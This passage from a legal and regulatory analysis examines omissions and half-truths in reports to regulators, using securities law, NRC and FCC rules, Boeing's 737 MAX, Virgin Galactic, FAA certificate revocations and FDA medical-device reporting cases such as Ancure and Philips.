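Investors also depend on what companies choose to tell them, and in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished between saying nothing and telling half the truth. Macquarie owned a business that stored a heavy fuel oil containing about 3% sulphur. In 2016, the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule that capped sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018, it announced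 that its customers had contracted for less storage, and its share price dropped 41%.

Moab, an investor, sued for fraud. It argued that Macquarie had broken a separate regulation, Item 303, which requires companies to disclose known trends likely to affect their income, and that this was enough to support the claim. The justices unanimously disagreed. Moab had sued under Rule 10b-5(b), which prohibits leaving out a material fact only if the omission makes "statements made" misleading. The rule covers half-truths, which the court described as statements that are accurate as far as they go but leave out an important qualification. It does not cover pure omissions, in which the speaker says nothing, in circumstances that give the silence no special significance.

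Moab responded that investors know the law requires companies to disclose such trends, so they take a filing that mentions none as a sign that there are none. The same argument could apply to an inspector who reads an accident report that mentions no earlier failures. The court replied that Moab's reasoning would remove the words "statements made" from the rule and turn a law against fraud into a law about disclosure. Kramer Levin's *Supreme Court Resolves Circuit Split* pointed out that the court did not explain when a half-truth becomes misleading.

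*Macquarie* ruled out private fraud claims based on silence alone, but companies can still be liable for some omissions. The Securities and Exchange Commission can enforce Item 303, and section 11(a) of the Securities Act lets investors sue if a registration statement leaves out a fact that it had to contain. A company files this statement before it offers securities to the public, so it is the closest equivalent to a permit application.

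There are good reasons for a permit regime to be stricter. An investor worried by a company's silence can sell the shares or spread the risk, and money can make up for a financial loss. When a regulator hears nothing, the product stays in use under its permit, and the people it might injure usually have no say in the matter. The company also accepted reporting duties in return for its permit.

The NRC's rule accordingly requires information from licence holders to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". A regulator with such a rule does not need Moab's argument, because the rule itself requires completeness. But a licence holder breaks the separate duty to volunteer safety information only if it has itself identified the information as significant, so a company that never assesses a worrying fact may have no duty to report it. Similarly, American hospitals failed to record harm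 that their staff had not regarded as harm.

Not every licensing authority goes this far. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, once proposed to prohibit omitting any material information bearing on any matter within its jurisdiction. Lawyers objected that this could require companies to disclose facts irrelevant to the case at hand. The FCC's *Amendment of Section 1.17 of the Commission's Rules Concerning Truthful Statements* (2003) instead prohibited only omissions that make a statement incorrect or misleading, a half-truth rule much like the one in *Macquarie*. The FCC can accept the narrower rule because a misleading broadcaster is less likely than a misleading reactor operator to cause a death.

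### Intent, recklessness and carelessness

An omission is intentional if someone leaves out a fact to keep the official from learning it. It is reckless if someone has reason to doubt the report but sends it without checking, which the NRC calls "careless disregard". It is merely careless if nobody noticed a gap that an ordinary check would have revealed.

Criminal punishment requires the most culpable state of mind. Section 1001 applies only to people who act "knowingly and willfully", so carelessness is not enough. The Justice Department takes the phrase to mean that they knew, in a general sense, that their conduct was unlawful. Most appeals courts do not also require an intent to deceive, but three do. Several courts have accepted deliberate blindness to the truth as a form of knowledge.

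Regulators' own penalties can also cover unintentional errors. The NRC's scale treats careless disregard as seriously as deliberate withholding, and ranks an innocent error with the same potential consequences one level lower. This makes sense, because a company could otherwise protect itself by not looking for problems. The FCC proposed to penalise negligent errors too, but the telephone company Verizon objected that people would qualify their statements artificially or remain silent. The agency's compromise requires written statements to have a reasonable basis, but prohibits only intentional errors and omissions in oral ones.

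For a regulator deciding whether to rely on a company again, carelessness can matter as much as intent, because a company that loses track of its own evidence may file another report as wrong as a deliberately false one. A careless company may need better records and a second reader for its reports. If a company has lied, the regulator needs either a way to check its reports independently or different people in charge of the company. Intent is also slow to prove, and a regulator may have to decide within days whether a product can stay in use. Even the long legal review at Cruise left room for doubt.

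Under the NRC's enforcement policy, the agency generally takes no action if a company finds and corrects an error before the agency has relied on the information or questioned it. After that point, the agency normally takes some action even if the company corrects the record. It may also punish an innocent oral mistake if the company later receives a transcript or summary containing the error and does not correct it in good time. In serious cases, a failure to correct or provide information can raise doubts about a company's "fundamental trustworthiness", and the NRC may then suspend or revoke its licence.

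### Hard cases

Suppose the fairground operator sends the inspector nine hours of camera footage without comment, and the bar opens for one second in the sixth hour. If the operator knows about that moment, it should tell the inspector where to look, because the inspector might make a decision before watching that far. If nobody at the company has found it, the operator has not left out anything it knew. In either case, handing over the footage is some evidence of good faith, as it was when Cruise sent its video to federal officials, but it does not replace an explanation.

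Suppose the inspector asks whether the bar was locked when the ride started. The operator truthfully answers yes but doesn't add that it opened halfway round. *Bronston* might protect a witness who gave that answer in court. As an account of the accident, the answer is a half-truth, and it would still be one if the inspector had asked a better question. An inspector who wasn't there can't be expected to guess what went wrong.

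Early findings are harder to report. Suppose a mechanic suspects a worn spring, but the laboratory needs two weeks to test it. If the operator reports the spring as the cause and is wrong, the inspector may close the wrong rides. If the operator waits, other rides with the same spring keep running. It can avoid both problems by reporting the suspicion, the reasons for it, and when the test results are due. The operator does not have to report every guess, but once it has started replacing springs on its other rides, it can hardly argue that the suspicion was too weak to mention.

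An operator can have good reasons to withhold a detail. The inspector may need to know how badly the rider was hurt, but not the rider's name. The operator can disclose that a control system has a security flaw without explaining how to exploit it. Legal privilege protects what the operator and its lawyer told each other about the accident, but telling a lawyer that the bar had opened before does not make that fact privileged. In each case the operator should state that it has withheld something and why. Otherwise the inspector may not know to demand the detail, arrange a secure way to receive it, or close the ride until the matter is settled.

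Finally, suppose the laboratory finds that the spring was sound and the lock was made of the wrong steel. A report that named the spring as the suspected cause was complete when the operator sent it, and the NRC would not normally penalise the operator if it corrected the report when the new information became available. But an operator that has read the laboratory's results and leaves the report unchanged has failed to correct it.

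### A worked example

A company delivers parcels by drone. Its permit requires it to report any injury to the aviation regulator within a day, and the regulator can ground its fleet. The company sends this notice on time:

> At 2:10 p.m. on 4 March, one of our drones lost power and came down in a garden. Its parachute opened. A resident received treatment for a cut hand. We have replaced the battery, and the drone is back in service.

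Every sentence is true. The company also knew eight other facts, and the regulator has to decide whether the fleet can keep flying.

| Fact left out | Is the notice incomplete without it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The parachute opened too low to slow the drone | Yes | Half-truth: the notice suggests that the parachute worked |
| 2. Two other drones lost power in February and landed in empty fields | Yes | Omission: the fault may affect the whole fleet |
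| 3. An engineer suspects a software update installed on every drone, and tests will take a week | Yes | Half-truth: the notice suggests that a new battery solved the problem |
| 4. The remote supervisor was watching 26 drones, but the permit allows 20 | Yes | Omission: the company was breaking a condition of its permit |
| 5. The resident's name and medical history | No | The regulator needs only the severity of the injury |
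| 6. The parcel contained shoes | No | The contents could not affect the decision |
| 7. The company's lawyer has estimated the likely damages | No | The estimate concerns the cost of the accident, not the safety of the drones |
| 8. The drones' radio link has a security flaw that played no part in the accident | No, but the company should report it separately | The flaw matters to the permit but does not change the account of this accident |

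The notice is incomplete without the February landings, even if they were near misses that the company's permit did not require it to report, because a regulator would treat a third loss of power very differently from a first. The lack of a reporting requirement could still be a good defence to a charge of concealment, which depends on a legal duty.

Leaving out the engineer's suspicion would have been easier to justify if the notice had not mentioned the battery. Even then, the omission would have mattered, because every drone had the suspected update and the regulator might have grounded the fleet until the tests were finished. Because of that possible grounding, the omission would rank among the most serious on the NRC's scale if the company had withheld the suspicion deliberately.

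The supervisor's workload is material even if it had nothing to do with the loss of power, because the regulator had set a limit on it as a condition of letting the drones fly. The company also has the most reason to hide this fact, since reporting it means admitting a violation. If the lawyer's estimate discusses the workload, the company can keep the estimate private but must still report how many drones the supervisor was watching.

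The security flaw belongs in a separate report because the regulator may need different experts to deal with it and a secure channel to receive the details. Failing to send that report doesn't make the accident notice incomplete, but it does mean the company has failed to disclose a different danger.

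## Aviation: groundings for silence and groundings for danger

### How the FAA grants and withdraws permission

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of a new airliner with a type certificate. Each aircraft built to that design also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is safe to fly. Airlines need an operating certificate from the FAA, workshops that repair aircraft parts need a repair station certificate, and companies that fly rockets need a launch licence.

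A grounding order can leave all of these in force. The order can take effect immediately if the head of the agency finds an air safety emergency, according to the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019). An emergency revocation, by contrast, ends one company's certificate.

After a rocket mishap, the FAA can ground the vehicle until it has approved an investigation report, but the operator usually carries out the investigation. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *Commercial Space Transportation* (2023) that the FAA had always let the operator investigate under FAA supervision. The agency had no criteria for deciding when to allow this and had not evaluated how well the process worked.

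### Virgin Galactic's missing report

Virgin Galactic flies people to the edge of space in a rocket plane that glides back to a runway in New Mexico. After a test flight in May 2021, the company announced that the FAA had approved its full commercial launch licence. On 11 July it flew its founder, Richard Branson, with five employees. On the way down, the rocket plane spent 1 minute and 41 seconds outside its assigned airspace.

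The public learned of this on 1 September, when the journalist Nicholas Schmidle reported in *The New Yorker* that the descent had been too shallow and had set off alarms in the cockpit. SpacePolicyOnline's *FAA To Virgin Galactic* (2021) reports that on 2 September the company announced its next flight, which was to carry two Italian air force officers and a researcher. Hours later the FAA barred the rocket plane from flying until the agency approved the final investigation report or decided that the problem did not affect public safety.

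The FAA already knew about the deviation when the article appeared. According to Virgin Galactic (2021), the agency had begun its inquiry three weeks earlier, on 11 August. The article may still have prompted the agency to announce the ban.

Virgin Galactic blamed high-altitude winds and said its pilots had responded as trained. It maintained that the craft had stayed within the horizontal limits of its airspace and had only dropped below the permitted altitude, without endangering anyone. It also pointed out that FAA representatives had been in its control room during the flight and had attended the debriefings.

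The FAA closed the inquiry on 29 September. It confirmed the deviation and found that Virgin Galactic had "failed to communicate the deviation to the FAA as required", according to its statement, reproduced in SpacePolicyOnline's *FAA Completes Investigation, Virgin Galactic Cleared to Fly* (2021). The FAA required the company to change how it communicated with the agency during flights. Virgin Galactic added steps to its procedures to ensure that it notified air traffic control in real time, and recalculated the airspace it needed so that future flights would have a larger protected area.

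These changes suggest why having officials in the control room had not been enough. Air traffic controllers can't keep other aircraft away from a descending rocket plane if they don't know that it has left its airspace. The company may have assumed that the FAA knew, while the part of the agency that needed the information did not have it. If so, the failure was partly that the company told the wrong people, and it was dangerous in itself.

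The announced ban lasted 27 days, though the FAA's closing statement implies that the company could not have flown at any time during the seven-week inquiry. Either way, the ban had little effect on the company, which had to postpone its next flight during the ban anyway because of a possible defect in a supplier's part. Wall (2021) reported in *FAA clears Virgin Galactic to start flying again* that the flight was now due in mid-October at the earliest.

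Inquiries into broken hardware have taken longer and required more changes. Virgin Galactic only had to redraw its airspace and improve its communications. But after an engine nozzle failed on a Blue Origin rocket in September 2022, the FAA (2023) took a year to close its inquiry and required 21 corrective actions, including a redesign of engine parts. The inquiry into SpaceX's Starship launch of April 2023 took less than five months, but the FAA (2023) listed 63 corrective actions and warned that closing the inquiry did not mean launches could resume immediately.

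The FAA addressed the missing report in both its finding and its conditions for return to flight, so this is the clearest aviation case of a grounding tied to silence. But when the agency announced the ban, it cited the deviation and did not mention the failure to report. It might well have grounded the craft even if the company had notified controllers at once. The FAA also did not determine whether the passengers had been in danger, because crew safety is outside its jurisdiction (Fortune, 2021).

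### What Boeing told one part of the FAA but not another

Before airlines can fly a new version of an existing airliner, separate groups at the FAA decide whether the design is airworthy and how much extra training pilots of the old version need. The Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decides on training, did not learn an important fact about Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing later admitted the details in its January 2021 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the Department of Justice.

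Boeing wanted the group to require no more than "Level B" training, which a pilot could complete in a few hours on a computer or tablet. A stricter requirement could have meant sessions in a full flight simulator, which would have made the aircraft less attractive to airlines. Boeing estimated that simulator training would cost $243.6 million.

The undisclosed fact concerned the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down by adjusting its horizontal tail. Boeing had created MCAS to correct the aircraft's handling in sharp, high-speed turns that airline passengers would not normally experience. In June 2015, the company told the Aircraft Evaluation Group that the software could activate only in such turns, which was true of the original design.

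Boeing then extended MCAS to nearly the whole speed range of the aircraft. It could now activate from about Mach 0.2 instead of Mach 0.6, which included the low speeds typical of take-off and landing. Boeing told the FAA staff assessing airworthiness, but not those deciding on training. In August 2016 the Aircraft Evaluation Group provisionally chose Level B training, partly because it believed the original description of MCAS.

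On 15 November 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because no one had told them. Up to this point they may have been badly informed, but neither then corrected what Boeing had told the regulators. When an official from the Aircraft Evaluation Group asked about the simulator session, the chief technical pilot concealed what he had learned. Boeing also told the group to delete MCAS from the report that determined what pilots' manuals and training materials had to include.

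Prosecutors cited Boeing's disclosure to other FAA staff as one reason for not imposing an independent monitor, along with their conclusion that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior management had not facilitated it. The disclosure makes a company-wide plan to hide MCAS less likely. But it did not help the officials setting the training requirement, who did not know that their colleagues had different information.

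The admissions bind Boeing, not the two pilots. A Texas jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of wire fraud in 2022.

### The faulty cockpit alert

Boeing was also slow to disclose a fault in a cockpit alert. The 737 MAX has sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the alert should warn pilots when the sensors' readings disagree. It was supposed to be standard on every MAX. In 2017, within months of the first deliveries, Boeing engineers found that the alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional display.

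Boeing said in a statement of 5 May 2019, republished by ASDNews (2019), that an internal review had concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety and that the repair could wait for the next planned software update. It said senior leaders were not involved in the review and learned of the fault only after a MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed on 29 October 2018.

The FAA did not learn of it until November 2018 either, when Boeing briefed the agency's Seattle certification office, according to Fox Business' *Boeing knew of Max software issue for a year before telling airlines*. Boeing's second internal review, in December, again concluded that there was no safety problem.

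Boeing regarded the alert as supplementary information that pilots did not need to fly safely. Even if Boeing was right, pilots had been relying on a false description of their aircraft. IndustryWeek's *Boeing Held Off for Months on Disclosing Cockpit Alert Change* reported a complaint from Jon Weaks, who led the pilots' union at Southwest Airlines, that until the crash "our manuals said that worked". The engineers' judgement that the fault was harmless also determined whether anyone outside Boeing heard of it. Unlike in the MCAS case, nobody has admitted that anyone meant to deceive.

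### A grounding based on two crashes

The Lion Air crash killed all 189 people on board, but the MAX kept flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing another 157. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March.

In its order, the FAA gave only a safety reason. Evidence that investigators obtained from the wreckage that day and newly refined satellite tracking data indicated similarities between the two flights, and the agency wanted to investigate whether they had a shared cause. The order does not mention MCAS, the alert or anything that Boeing had failed to disclose. It banned US airlines from flying the MAX anywhere and everyone else from flying it in US territory. Aircraft already in the air could finish their flights, and airlines could obtain permits to move empty aircraft.

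The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, after 20 months. Its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* required corrective action on existing aircraft before further flight, along with maintenance and new pilot training. Boeing did not have to explain its past dealings with the Aircraft Evaluation Group, whereas Cruise had to explain to the California DMV why it had not shared complete data.

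Withholding the information may still have contributed to the danger. In October 2022, a federal court held that relatives of people killed in the crashes were crime victims, because Boeing's conspiracy had directly and proximately harmed them. If the Aircraft Evaluation Group had known how widely MCAS could operate, it might have required more training or kept the software in its report, and the crews might have recognised what was happening. The FAA could ground the aircraft without establishing any of this.

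### The criminal case and Boeing's delegated powers

Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States for deceiving the Aircraft Evaluation Group. Under the 2021 agreement, they deferred the case for three years and Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion. Of this, $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines that had lost money in the grounding, and $500 million was for the families of those killed. The remaining $243.6 million was a criminal penalty, equal to the estimated cost of the simulator training. The agreement did not bind the FAA, so the agency could still act against Boeing's certificates.

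In May 2024, the Justice Department declared that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to build an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal that December. The two sides replaced it with the Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025). Boeing again admitted the facts and agreed to pay a further $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million to the families. It also agreed to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety, and to hire an independent compliance consultant. Its obligations last at least two years, into 2027.

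Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. He said he had no authority to reject the government's decision. The families appealed, but the Fifth Circuit (2026) ruled against them on 31 March. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the court refused a rehearing on 22 May and formally ended the appeal on 18 June. Boeing has therefore admitted the conspiracy twice without being convicted of it.

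Boeing also lost some of its delegated authority. The FAA lets some manufacturers do certification work on its behalf, and a unit within Boeing had been issuing airworthiness certificates for newly built aircraft. The FAA took over this work for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 the FAA (2025) let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some aircraft, in alternate weeks with the agency. Over eight months, inspections found similar production quality whoever issued the certificates, and the FAA (2026) returned the work to Boeing in full on 20 July 2026.

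The FAA attributes the 2019 decision to the crashes and the 2022 decision to production quality, although checking each aircraft itself instead of relying on Boeing's word may look like a penalty for withholding. It restored Boeing's power to certify aircraft based on evidence of how well the company built them, not how openly it reported problems. Boeing could still sell the MAX without that power, because it could deliver aircraft that FAA inspectors had certified. Of the measures taken against Boeing, only the prosecution was explicitly about what it had withheld.

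### Revocation for false records

The FAA has been much harsher with small companies that falsify records, although aviation rules also protect many people who promptly report their own mistakes. In July 2019 the FAA revoked the repair station certificate of Porterfield Propellers, a workshop in Abernathy, Texas, by emergency order (FAA, 2019). It alleged that the company had knowingly falsified records for two propellers from a Piper Aztec, a small twin-engined aeroplane. The records listed a magnetic particle inspection, which reveals cracks in metal, of the clamps that hold the blades, but the FAA alleged that this inspection had not taken place.

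This comes close to a case about candour alone. The falsification would have been just as serious if the clamps had been sound, and the order came 21 months after the false entry, so the FAA was not reacting to a crack it had just found. Even so, the FAA also accused the company of conducting improper inspections, and the false record and the missing safety check were part of the same act.

Other revocations also combine these grounds. The FAA (2019) accused Tandem Aviation of skipping a required 28-hour test of an aircraft brake system part and recording that it had tested the part properly. The FAA (2020) accused a Puerto Rican company of falsely recording that six engine inspections had followed the manufacturer's instructions, and of using unqualified staff. The FAA's *In the matter of Elvin Ortiz* describes the revocation of Arlet Aviation's certificate for inadequate propeller maintenance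 and false records of that work.

In February 2026, the FAA (2026) revoked the operating certificate of StarFlite Aviation, a Houston company, over false training records. Over five years, its managers allegedly recorded flight tests that never took place for at least ten pilots, including the chief pilot. The FAA linked the false records to danger because the company had used unqualified pilots on at least 170 flights. It revoked the certificate immediately, without first trying milder measures, because the conduct showed "a disregard for the safety of the flying public", according to Halldale's *FAA Revokes Operator Certificate After Systematic Falsification of Pilot Training Records*.

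False records can be hard to detect from outside because they look the same as honest ones. In another case, the FAA started investigating the repair company AeroBearings only after two customers complained to its hotline about the quality of overhauled bearings, Aviation Maintenance Magazine reported. The agency then accused the company of falsely certifying that the repairs met federal rules.

### Why the consequences differed

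| | Virgin Galactic | Boeing 737 MAX | Repair stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company withheld | Its craft's departure from assigned airspace | The extension of MCAS; for about a year, the alert fault | The fact that it had not done required work properly |
| Who revealed it | A journalist told the public; the FAA was already investigating | The extension of MCAS came to light after the Lion Air crash; Boeing disclosed the alert fault | Customers' complaints started the AeroBearings inquiry |
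| Ground for withdrawing permission | The deviation; the FAA later added the failure to report it | Two crashes | False records and improper work |
| Time without permission | 27 days from the announced ban | 20 months | Indefinite, because the FAA revoked the certificates |
| What restored it | Better communication and a larger protected airspace | Design changes, maintenance and pilot training | A revoked company must apply afresh |

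The length of these groundings does not reflect how badly each company misled the FAA. Boeing admitted an intentional deception, but the MAX remained grounded for 20 months because its design and the training for it needed work. Virgin Galactic could correct its procedures within weeks. The repair stations had the most lasting loss, though their false records concerned far fewer aircraft.

Part of the reason is probably that grounding the MAX to punish Boeing's silence would have hurt airlines that had done nothing wrong, whereas a propeller workshop's customers can go elsewhere. The safety grounding had already cost the airlines enough for Boeing to agree to $1.77 billion in compensation. Timing also mattered, because Boeing admitted the deception in January 2021, two months after the FAA had allowed the corrected aircraft to fly again. A suspension then would have grounded aircraft that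 the agency had just judged safe.

The kinds of information also differed. Once a workshop has returned a part, its inspection record may be the only evidence that the part is safe. If the FAA can't trust one such record, it has reason to doubt every other part the workshop has certified. But the FAA could examine and test MCAS for itself once it knew what to look for.

None of this fully explains the difference in treatment. In April 2024, Boeing told prosecutors that workers at its 787 factory in South Carolina had marked unfinished production steps as complete. These records also supported airworthiness certificates. Boeing had disclosed the problem itself, and prosecutors found that the workers had not understood the rules, whereas the FAA accused Porterfield of knowingly falsifying records. But Boeing had also received hundreds of internal reports of improperly stamped records, and prosecutors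 concluded that it had not done enough to check whether its training was working. They counted the false records towards Boeing's breach of the 2021 agreement, but the FAA renewed the company's authority to certify on the agency's behalf for three years from June 2025.

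## Medical devices: malfunction reports that were never filed

When a medical device fails, often only the surgical team and the manufacturer know what happened. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before they go on sale, but afterwards it relies heavily on reports from manufacturers, importers and hospitals.

### Who must report, and when

The eCFR section *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires a manufacturer to report when it has information that "reasonably suggests" that one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause or contribute to death or serious injury. A malfunction is any failure to work as intended or to meet the device's specifications, including the claims on its label.

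The table combines the Code of Federal Regulations' deadlines for manufacturers with those for hospitals, from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally, what are the reporting requirements that apply*, and for importers, from the eCFR's *If I am an importer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury or reportable malfunction | FDA | 30 calendar days |
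| Manufacturer | Event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm, or that the FDA has asked about in writing | FDA | 5 work days |
| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital or similar facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
| Hospital or similar facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |

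A manufacturer that later obtains information missing from its first report must correct the report by filing a supplement. If it begins to repair, relabel or otherwise correct a device to reduce a health risk, a separate rule requires it to tell the FDA within 10 working days.

Under *21 CFR Part 803*, the 30-day reporting period starts when any of the manufacturer's employees becomes aware of the event. A company therefore can't gain time by not telling the staff who write its reports. In this respect the rule is stricter than the one for nuclear reactors.

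A missing report also changes a device's legal status. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Magellan Diagnostics, Inc* (2024) explains that a device is "misbranded" if its manufacturer has failed to file a required malfunction report or notice of a correction. Federal law prohibits shipping misbranded devices between states. A company that stops reporting therefore legally loses the right to sell the device, but sales can continue until somebody finds out and enforces the law.

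### Recalls, withdrawals, decrees and import bans

A recall can be voluntary or mandatory. RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices* notes that users may not have to stop using a recalled device or send it back. Some recalls only change the instructions. Withdrawal of approval goes much further but is slower.

The agency can also go to court, where the company may agree to a consent decree, a court order that restricts what it may make or sell. Philips (2024), which signed one, explained that such restrictions end once the company has met its obligations, so a decree works much like a suspension. For devices made abroad, the FDA can issue an import alert, which blocks them from entering the country. Neither measure requires the agency to withdraw its approval.

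### Ancure's 2,628 missing reports

In September 1999, the FDA approved the Ancure system, which surgeons used to treat a dangerous bulge in the aorta, the body's main artery. EndoVascular Technologies, a Californian subsidiary of the device company Guidant, made the system. The later criminal case concerned the delivery system, which carried the implant into place and could become stuck inside the patient. The implant itself was not at issue.

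The company had an unusually complete record of these failures. As a condition of the approval, one of its sales representatives attended every operation, and staff repeatedly tabulated the malfunctions and sent the results to company officials. Yet by March 2001 the company had filed only 172 reports, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2003). It later admitted that it should have filed another 2,628, so the FDA had received about 6% of the required reports. The company had sold 7,632 devices. The unreported incidents included 12 deaths and 57 cases in which surgeons had to switch to a more invasive emergency operation.

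Switching to open surgery was reportable, and sales representatives tried to avoid it by talking doctors through another way to free a stuck device, which was to break its handle and pull out the catheters one by one. Nobody had tested this technique, trained the doctors in it or asked the FDA to approve it. After a patient died in an operation that used it, a group of employees concluded that the company had to inform the FDA. The company did not, and its representatives kept describing the technique to surgeons.

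In July 2000 an FDA inspector asked the company for every complaint about one type of malfunction. The company gave him a list of 55, although it knew of hundreds. Even if every complaint on the list was genuine, the company falsely presented the list as complete. The inspector had no independent list to check it against.

Seven EndoVascular employees reported the company to the FDA in an anonymous letter in October 2000. The FDA's *Office of Criminal Investigation 2003* mentions two anonymous letters and an inquiry from Senator Edward Kennedy's office. The company then authorised an investigation, which confirmed some of the employees' claims. It withdrew Ancure from the market on 15 March 2001, and eight days later told the FDA about most of the missing reports and the handle-breaking technique.

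The company put Ancure back on sale five months after the recall, according to the Associated Press' *Company ordered to pay $92 million in penalties*. The FDA allowed this with changes to the warnings and the instructions for doctors. It could have begun proceedings to withdraw the approval, since deliberately failing to make required reports is one of the statutory grounds. That it let the device return suggests it considered Ancure acceptable if surgeons knew the risks. If the company had reported the early failures, it might have made the same changes to the warnings without halting sales.

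In June 2003, EndoVascular pleaded guilty to nine felony counts of shipping misbranded devices and one of making false statements to the FDA. It agreed to pay $92.4 million in criminal and civil penalties. BioWorld reported that Guidant said it would discontinue the product about a week after the settlement became public. In 2010 Guidant also pleaded guilty, over its failure to report safety problems with heart defibrillators, with a penalty of more than $296 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Pleads Guilty for Not Reporting Defibrillator Safety Problems*.

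### What the Philips decree rests on

Philips Respironics makes ventilators and machines that blow air through a mask to treat sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. In June 2021 it announced a recall of 15 million devices worldwide because the foam that muffled their noise could break down. Users might then swallow or inhale the particles or breathe in chemicals.

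ProPublica and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* reported in 2023 that Philips had held back thousands of complaints about the foam over more than a decade. In April 2024 a federal court entered a consent decree that barred the company from making or selling most of its sleep and breathing machines at its Pennsylvania sites. MassDevice reported that Philips may not sell its sleep apnoea machines in the United States until it meets the decree's requirements. The decree rests mainly on how Philips made the machines, rather than on the complaints it reportedly held back.

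The government's complaint alleged that Philips Respironics' manufacturing broke federal quality rules, with violations observed by inspectors at several sites, and that the company had not told the FDA about specific corrections or removals of devices, according to the FDA's *Federal Court Enters Consent Decree Against Philips Respironics Following Recall*. The second allegation concerns reporting, but failing to pass on complaints or malfunctions is a different offence, and neither the FDA nor the Justice Department listed it among the violations when they announced the decree. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Enjoins Philips Respironics* adds that inspectors had found similar violations before, and that the FDA had already sent two warning letters about one of the factories. Philips agreed to the decree without a finding of liability.

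The conditions for resuming sales also focus more on the devices and factories than on reporting. Philips must complete an agreed programme of repairs, replacements and refunds, and outside experts must inspect its factories and review its tests of the new foam. It must also comply with the rules on reporting malfunctions and corrections. The ban has no fixed end date, and production can resume only when the FDA confirms in writing that the company complies. Philips therefore needs some candour to resume sales, but a company with a perfect reporting record and the same factories would probably have faced a similar order.

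The decree came almost three years after the recall. Talks between Philips and the government began in July 2022, after an inspection in late 2021. The decree exempted devices that the FDA considered medically necessary, and the agency believed other manufacturers could meet the demand for sleep apnoea machines.

### The Application Integrity Policy

The FDA does have a procedure that starts from a company's honesty. In 1988, a congressional subcommittee began investigating manufacturers of generic drugs. Four FDA employees turned out to have accepted illegal payments from them, and by July 1991 the agency had found that eleven companies had falsified data in their applications. It responded with a policy on *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991), now known as the Application Integrity Policy. It covers devices as well as drugs, and works as follows:

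1. FDA staff investigate a suspected "wrongful act". This can be a bribe, a fraudulent application or an untrue statement of a material fact, which the FDA's *Application Integrity Policy* defines to include an omission. A pattern of careless errors also counts, even if nobody meant to deceive.
2. The branch of the FDA responsible for the product decides whether to apply the policy. It generally needs evidence of a pattern or practice that raises a significant question about the reliability of the company's data.
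3. The head of that branch sends the company a letter, and reviewers stop scientific work on the affected applications. These can include every application the company has pending and any it files later. The agency need not hold a hearing first.
4. The company arranges an internal review, with a qualified outside consultant, to find every wrongful act. The FDA should receive the consultant's reports at the same time as the company, and carries out its own inspection.
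5. The company prepares and carries out a corrective plan. It must remove anyone who was or may have been involved from authority over matters that the FDA regulates.
6. The FDA inspects the company again and, if satisfied, resumes its reviews.

A company whose application contained fraudulent data normally has to file a new one, and its most senior responsible official must certify that the new application is true. If the FDA has already approved a product based on such data, it ordinarily moves to withdraw the approval.

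This is the most formal version of a candour ground among the rules discussed so far. The FDA can stop reviewing applications when it has good reason to doubt the evidence, without having to show that a product is dangerous. During the public consultation, some commenters wanted the agency to stop only the reviews that the wrongdoing had directly affected. The FDA replied that every company caught paying FDA employees had also submitted fraudulent material, and that fraud or discrepancies in one application had usually led investigators to more in others. That experience came from a scandal in the generic drug industry, so it may overstate how often one omission is a sign of more.

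The policy mainly holds up new permissions, so existing products can stay on sale unless the FDA takes separate action against them. The agency can also keep reviewing an application if the product is medically necessary or has only one supplier. The policy also gives companies little reason to confess. One commenter pointed out that a company that discovered its own fraud, and thought the FDA was unlikely to find it, would gain nothing by coming forward. The FDA agreed that incentives mattered but left them to other policies.

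### Gliatech and Ranbaxy

In December 2000, the FDA applied the policy to Gliatech, which made Adcon-L, a gel used in lower-back surgery to keep tissues from sticking together. The agency questioned post-approval data on the gel and suspended review of one application and two supplements, according to The Gray Sheet's *Gliatech*. The gel left the US market the next month. The company hired an independent auditor, submitted a corrective plan and pleaded guilty to six misdemeanours, including filing false reports and failing to file malfunction reports, according to The Gray Sheet's *Gliatech guilty plea*.

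BioCentury's *Adcon-L bioresorbable barrier gel regulatory update* (2002) reported that Gliatech could not relaunch the gel in the United States until it had satisfied the FDA under the policy. In a later settlement, the company agreed to have an independent auditor check and certify everything it submitted about the technology for two years. By then it was in bankruptcy and planned to auction the product, according to The Gray Sheet's *Gliatech Adcon*. A large manufacturer could have waited out the same delay, but Gliatech had far fewer resources.

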